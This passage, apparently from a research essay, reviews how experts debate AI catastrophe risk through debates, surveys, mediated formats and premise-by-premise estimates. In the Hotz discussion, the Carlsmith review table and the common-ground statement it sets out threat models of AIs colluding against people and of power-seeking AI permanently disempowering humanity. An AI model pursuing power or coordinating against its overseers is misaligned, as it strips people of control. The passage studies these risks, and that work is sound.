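The programmer George Hotz also thought his live debate with Yudkowsky had produced something worth testing. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written the next day as geohot, he was glad they had reached "an empirical point of disagreement" over whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The answer could matter a lot, because AIs that can trust each other might act together against people, while AIs that can't might hold each other back. Yudkowsky thought they would cooperate, but Hotz was 99% sure that complex real-world systems could not. He knew MIRI had shown that certain programs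 could cooperate by reading each other's code, but said he would never show his own code to someone he was negotiating with.

This is a clear disagreement, but it may not be a crux for Hotz. He also argued that human brains together have about 80,000 times the computing power of all machines, and that the machines' total doubles every four years, so they would need 16 doublings, or 64 years, to catch up. He expected the economy to eventually double every two years, which he thought "sounds awesome". This argument for a slow and manageable transition would still stand if AIs turned out to be good at cooperating, so he might remain just as calm.

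Shapira deliberately looks for cruxes and does not expect to persuade his guests. Before a two-hour debate with Hanson, he practised stating Hanson's position as Hanson would, but he still failed to anticipate some of the answers. The debate revealed an important difference in how they measure AI progress. Hanson looks at the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and thinks human-level AI could take a century. Shapira looks at how many kinds of problem AI can solve and how well. Hanson said he would need a theory of why he should track anything else. Shapira later spent five hours reviewing the recording and came up with much better replies. He estimated that in the debate he had made only about 60% of the case he could have made with unlimited time. His experience suggests that a live debate can help participants find a crux but is poorly suited to examining it.

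For the debate in Berkeley, Shapira divided his case into three claims: that an AI with godlike abilities is coming soon, that people won't align the first ones, and that even aligned ones would lead to a deadly outcome. This makes it easier to see which step a challenger rejects. But the audience decided when to replace the challenger, and one moderator who likes the format complains that audiences often remove good debaters for making an argument the audience disagrees with.

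Recorded changes of mind are rare. Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025) describes one on Shapira's podcast, where Liam Robins, a mathematics student, raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 8%. The show calls this one of the biggest changes its host had witnessed.

Robins broke the dispute into steps. He gave a 30% chance that greater intelligence would make an AI morally good, then cut it to between 15% and 20% after discussing intelligent psychopaths. His steps led to a 38% chance of catastrophe, but he had reduced this to 3% because earlier predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters expected things to go well, and AI insiders and officials seemed unconcerned. After Shapira questioned how much the insiders' calm should count, Robins made a smaller reduction, to 8%. The biggest change to his final estimate therefore came from reconsidering whose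 opinions to trust. Robins was a student without decades of published forecasts to defend, so the case doesn't show that the same conversation would change Hanson's mind.

### The Harvard audience

The best figures on a live event come from Kestin and Soares, who matched people's answers before and after Soares's talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. These 89 estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

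| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

Before the talk, how much people had heard about the subject made no clear difference to their estimates. Afterwards, those who had heard least tended to give the highest estimates, so the talk persuaded people but also widened the differences between their estimates. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any group, though an hour with one speaker is a weak basis for so much extra certainty.

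Several things limit the result. Soares had a stake in it as speaker, co-author of the study and president of MIRI, and the talk promoted the argument of a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, the other author, ran the conversation. People chose to attend, and their median estimate was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Two of ten experts could easily have moved down by chance. No sceptic gave an equally long talk, and newcomers might have moved just as far the other way after hearing one.

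### Moderators, long sessions and AI mediators

In a mediated exchange, a third party sets tasks, asks for restatements or steers the discussion towards cruxes. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* describes several attempts from the moderator's perspective. At one conference, Kokotajlo debated computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, and Dean Ball debated legal scholar Gabriel Weil. The moderator gave each debater blocks of time to control the discussion. Both pairs still took a long time to reach the substance, and Ball and Weil said they hadn't really understood each other's positions beforehand. They also had little interest in following a moderator, so Ball spent much of the time on the defensive.

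The moderator thought debaters can't admit mistakes while they worry about how they look, and so tried formats that gave the status to someone else. In one set of ten-minute debates, a "king" chose the topic, two "knights" argued and a "fool" asked questions. In a panel on American politics, one respected questioner steered the discussion to satisfy their own curiosity. The moderator liked this format best and concluded that having a knowledgeable questioner who insists on answers matters a lot. The moderator gave the example of Patel, whose guests Erdil and Kokotajlo did identify their main disagreement early on. But the moderator was judging how interesting the events felt, and a more interesting debate may not change anyone's beliefs.

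One reader of the 2021 discussions proposed that two experts from opposing schools work on their disagreement for six months as their main job. The reader argued that a week of discussion between such experts usually fails, so another failure shows little about what a longer attempt could do. The reader guessed that many researchers privately gave their opponents a 5% to 25% chance of being largely right. If so, six months of work would be a small burden compared with the harm of being wrong about extinction. The reader conceded that the best-known researchers might be too busy and that a realistic version would use less prominent people.

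The 2023 forecasting study, in which the groups hardly changed their views, casts doubt on this plan but doesn't refute it, because the median sceptic spent only 80 hours on the whole project. A pair working together full-time for six months would spend about 1,000 hours. Long sessions may also be unnecessary for some purposes. *Why They Disagree* argues that its computer analysis of podcasts gives bystanders much the same picture of the debate as months of adversarial collaboration. That picture can help the audience, but opponents who didn't produce it themselves may not accept it.

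AI mediators have done better on other subjects. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues with a language model called the Habermas Machine. The model turned people's written opinions into a group statement and revised it after they criticised it. It found common ground better than human mediators and left groups less divided, although its revised statements gave minority opinions disproportionate weight. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) looked at how people prepare for a group discussion of policy. Discussion narrowed the gap between a group's two most extreme opinions by 0.56 on the study's scale when an AI had first guided each person's reflection, and by 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions.

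Both results concern policy opinions, and people who agree on a statement can still have a large disagreement. Alexander and Pinker, for example, might both sign a statement that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but give very different odds of extinction.

A closer parallel is a dispute among psychologists over why people overestimate the number of minority faces in a crowd. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to set out each camp's claims and suggest experiments. People then refined the designs and ran two of them. Once both camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the convergence may be mostly due to the new data, and nobody can run a comparable experiment on a superintelligence.

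AI might still help opponents choose what to discuss. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to split a forecasting question into four to eight smaller ones, guess where well-informed forecasters would disagree, and focus on the disagreements that would shift the forecast most.

### Format or commitment?

The formats are hard to compare because different people used them. Newcomers and a student changed their views after live events, while people who had argued about AI for years mostly kept theirs, whether the exchange was written, live or mediated. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued both in writing and in person, and didn't converge in either format. At Harvard, everyone attended the same event, and the people who changed their views were mostly those who had heard less about the subject beforehand. This suggests that the participants matter more than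 the format. However, an expert may keep the same view because the talk contained nothing new, rather than out of commitment to that view.

An experiment could separate the effect of format from that of prior public commitment. Researchers would recruit pairs of opponents who start equally far apart and know the arguments equally well. In half the pairs, both people would have published their estimates, and in the other half neither would have taken a public position. The researchers would randomly assign each pair to letters, live conversation or mediated sessions, with the same number of hours and no audience. They would record each person's estimated probability of catastrophe before, just after and six months later. Each person would also write out the opponent's case for the opponent to grade, and name the main crux without seeing the opponent's answer. The published pairs should converge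 less in every format if commitment is the obstacle, while the same format should do best in both groups if format is the obstacle.

It would be hard to find enough people for an experiment comparing the formats. If the amount by which pairs close their gap has a standard deviation of one doubling of the odds, researchers would need about 63 pairs per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a doubling between two formats. Testing three formats at two levels of commitment would take 378 pairs, half of them publicly committed, which is far more than have ever debated AI on the record. A design needing fewer pairs would have each committed pair argue three different questions, one in each format and in random order, so that researchers could compare the same pair's results across formats.

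Without such an experiment, the existing record supports only a rough comparison:

| Format | Did beliefs converge? | Could each side restate the other's case? | Did they agree on what divides them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts and letters | No clear sign | Often not | Partly |
| Chat logs | Very little | Partly, after corrections | Partly, late in the discussion |
| Live debates and podcasts | Rarely | Seldom tested | Sometimes, by the debaters' own accounts |
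| Mediated exchanges about AI | Very little | Mostly, in the 2023 study | Partly |
| AI-assisted exchanges on other subjects | Yes, to some extent | Unclear | Yes, in the dispute about faces |

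## Proposed changes in how AI risk is argued

If committed opponents rarely persuade each other in any format, they could pursue other goals. Writers on AI have proposed that opponents publish what they agree on, support the same policies for different reasons, replace the single probability of doom with measures of how much anyone knows, or let outside reviewers put a number on each premise of an argument.

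### Writing down what both sides accept

Two essays from April 2025 make very different forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AIs automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, as with electricity or the internet.

That July, people from both teams attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement from conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground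 between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. By "strong AGI" they mean AI that can do almost everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| What they agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether a laboratory can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
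| AI will soon match experts on most existing tests | How well test scores predict usefulness at work |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived | How long such failures will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
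| Current AIs should not control critical systems | Whether later ones could, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits | Nothing stated |
| Governments need their own technical expertise | Nothing stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| A secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous | Whether AIs that do AI research could cause one |

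*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recommends that people become "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Such statements can make each side's view easier for the other side's supporters to accept. The paper is about a different divide, between people who study AI's present harms and people who fear losing control of it, but the advice also applies to debates over AI catastrophe.

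The agreement's main weakness is that it mostly covers the years when the two theories predict nearly the same things. Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on for the same reason. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. The joint statement doesn't settle either dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor devote a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

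Opponents can also agree on something false. The *AI 2027* team accepted the forecast about 2029 "only barely", because their median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Christiano saw a serious chance of superintelligence before 2029 unless developers slowed down.

The statement shows that opponents can agree in writing on what divides them. It gives no estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe from before and after the work, so it can't show whether anyone's beliefs converged. The two teams are now trying to develop measurements that would show early which of the futures they describe is coming.

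### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example, because countries with incompatible philosophies could all support its list of rights.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that people who disagree about AI's risks agree on policies they can support for different reasons. They think this approach suits disputes that nobody can settle soon but that involve an urgent practical problem. They also applied it to the divide between people focused on present harms and people focused on long-term dangers. For example, someone worried about elections and someone worried about humanity's long-term future can both support rules against AI-generated disinformation,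 because a society that can't tell what is true will handle either problem badly.

Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball worked together on transparency policy despite disagreeing about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month they jointly published the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), in which they wrote that they still disagreed about the bill but had found wide areas of agreement in private. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports support for more openness or outside oversight from Bengio and from Gary Marcus, who is usually sceptical of AI safety concerns. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that transparency rules could supply the evidence policymakers need to decide whether to regulate further. If so, the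 rules might eventually help to settle the dispute that their supporters set aside.

Some sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study seemed ready for this kind of agreement. One called a 1% risk high. Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high".

This table uses invented shares and costs to show the extent to which that is true. As before, a precaution is worth taking when its benefit (here the risk times the share of it removed) exceeds its cost.

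| Measure | Share of risk removed | Cost as a fraction of the loss | Benefit if the risk is 1% | Benefit if the risk is 25% | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | 2% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.5% | Both |
| Official approval before large training runs | 20% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 5% | Only the concerned person |
| A worldwide halt | 50% | 2% | 0.5% | 12.5% | Only the concerned person |

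The sceptic who wanted the same policy at 1% and 25% is right about audits but wrong about a halt, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4%. The study's median sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.12%, would reject even the audits on these figures, because the benefit would be only 0.0024%. But that sceptic might still want audits to catch fraud or leaks of private data, so an agreement that doesn't require shared reasons can include such people.

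The measures both sides accept may do little about the danger one side fears. After the audits, the concerned person still sees a risk of 24.5%. Ball thinks it fairly unlikely that a superintelligence would turn against humanity. In Ball's 80,000 Hours interview, the interviewer suggested that the best single predictor of people's views on governing AI is probably how plausible they find a loss of control. Some concerned people want to go much further than audits. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, for example, is part of a larger plan that depends on a deal between the US and China, designed to work even if neither trusts the other. Few people who put the risk at 1% would accept the sacrifices that larger plan might require.

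Stix and Maas also warn that people who never discussed their reasons can't tell when their agreement will break down. The joint statement has this problem, since its authors all oppose giving current AIs control of critical systems but might disagree once somebody claims to have proved an AI safe. People may also settle on a principle too vague to commit them to anything, such as "responsible AI development", so Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on specific actions, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

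### Separating evidence from ignorance

"P(doom)" is a common nickname for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. According to Bristow and colleagues, people with many different views criticise it as subjective, alarmist and unscientific. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper, Lohn (2026) makes the more precise complaint that a single number mixes randomness with ignorance.

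Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the rest. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has one. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and Lohn calls this 1/6 your belief. You also know that two sides have no star, so at most four of the six could have one, and this 4/6 is the plausibility. The difference between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is your ignorance. Once you have seen every side, belief, plausibility and probability are equal.

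For AI, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. He then shows that the two groups in the 2023 study, which began at 0.1% and 25%, could in principle hold exactly the same belief:

| | Belief (C) | Certainty against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
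|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this case the groups would waste their time arguing over the evidence for a catastrophe, because their disagreement would be about how much evidence there is against one and how much anybody knows. But no one asked the participants for these figures, and Lohn infers from the reasons they gave that their beliefs probably differed too.

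The example also shows a weakness of the method. The concerned group's 25% comes from dividing one tiny number by another. If the group moved just another 0.05 percentage points from ignorance to evidence for catastrophe, its probability would rise to 40%.

Combining several experts' answers causes more trouble. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both treat the rest as unknown, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one common rule gives a combined belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. He adds that forecasters have had far more practice estimating probabilities than answering the new questions, so their answers to the new questions may be less accurate.

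Another good argument for keeping the single number is that it exposes disagreement. Two people who both call a catastrophe plausible may put it at 1% and 25%, and they will discover this only if someone asks them for a number. A wide range is also hard to use. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 2%, a minister can't use a range of 0.05% to 99.85% to decide whether to take it. A forecaster who gives such a range can hardly turn out to be wrong, so nobody can build a record of accuracy that way.

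Lohn's actual recommendation avoids most of this problem, because he wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He knew of no one who had used belief and plausibility to study AI risk. Putting all three questions to a group of sceptics and a group of concerned experts would be an easy first test.

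### Publishing the argument one premise at a time

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy wrote a report arguing that AI systems that seek power might cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to estimate the risk at about 5%, as the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* explains. Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their responses and those of 21 superforecasters who reviewed the report later.

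The estimates in the first twelve public reviews ranged from the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure of more than 77%. The middle two were 2% and 3.5%. The table shows some of the answers. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Thorstad | Ben Garfinkel | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build powerful AI that makes and carries out plans | 75% | 30% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
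| They have strong incentives to build it | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 0.1% | 15% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.5% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
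| **Overall estimate** | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

For some pairs of participants, the exercise showed clearly where they disagreed. Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agree on when people could build such AI and on whether losing power for good would be a catastrophe. Most of the gap between them comes from two other premises. Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's on the difficulty of building safe versions, and 190 times Thorstad's on whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of power.

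The comparison with the superforecasters is even more useful, because it shows disagreements that the overall estimates of 1% and 5% hide. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They thought people would probably be able to build dangerous AI and would be tempted to do so, but that it would rarely gain much power. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) adds that the last premise is largely a question of ethics, which is one reason he did not defer to their 40% estimate for it.

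The exercise worked less well when reviewers rejected the list of premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. He preferred to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive, and he combined the later premises into one. Other reviewers' overall estimates did not match the product of their estimates for each premise. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%, partly because he was wary of the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel was surprised that his came to 0.4%, and said he would have guessed a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate.

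A dispute over a premise can also be a dispute over what a word means. Garfinkel wrote that he and Carlsmith still did not understand each other's views on planning. His example was AlphaGo, which normally simulates many possible continuations before it moves. Without that search, it chooses a move in one pass through its network, and giving it more time doesn't improve the move. Garfinkel would not normally call this single pass planning. Carlsmith used the word more loosely, for any process that does something like simulation and acts on the result. They would have to settle what they meant by planning before they could know whether they disagreed about the first premise.

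Precise numbers helped in another exchange. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith were arguing about how soon such AI might arrive when Kokotajlo noticed that he gave it a 50% chance by 2030 and Carlsmith gave it 20%. He concluded that they had "relatively little to argue about". Carlsmith answered that the difference could well matter for decisions. They then compared their forecasts in more detail, cleared up a misunderstanding about the shape of the curves and listed what they agreed on. Without the numbers, they might have argued for much longer without realizing that their disagreement was smaller than they thought.

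But finding the point of dispute did not settle it, and Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on long-term questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, which is harder to argue about than whether a consideration matters. His own estimate had already risen from about 5% to more than 10% within a year of the report.

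The reviewers all answered questions that Carlsmith had written. In an untested variation, two opponents, such as Soares and Thorstad, would write the list of premises together before either assigned probabilities. This would take longer, and they might fail to agree on a list, but a reviewer who had helped write the premises could not later blame the premises for the result.
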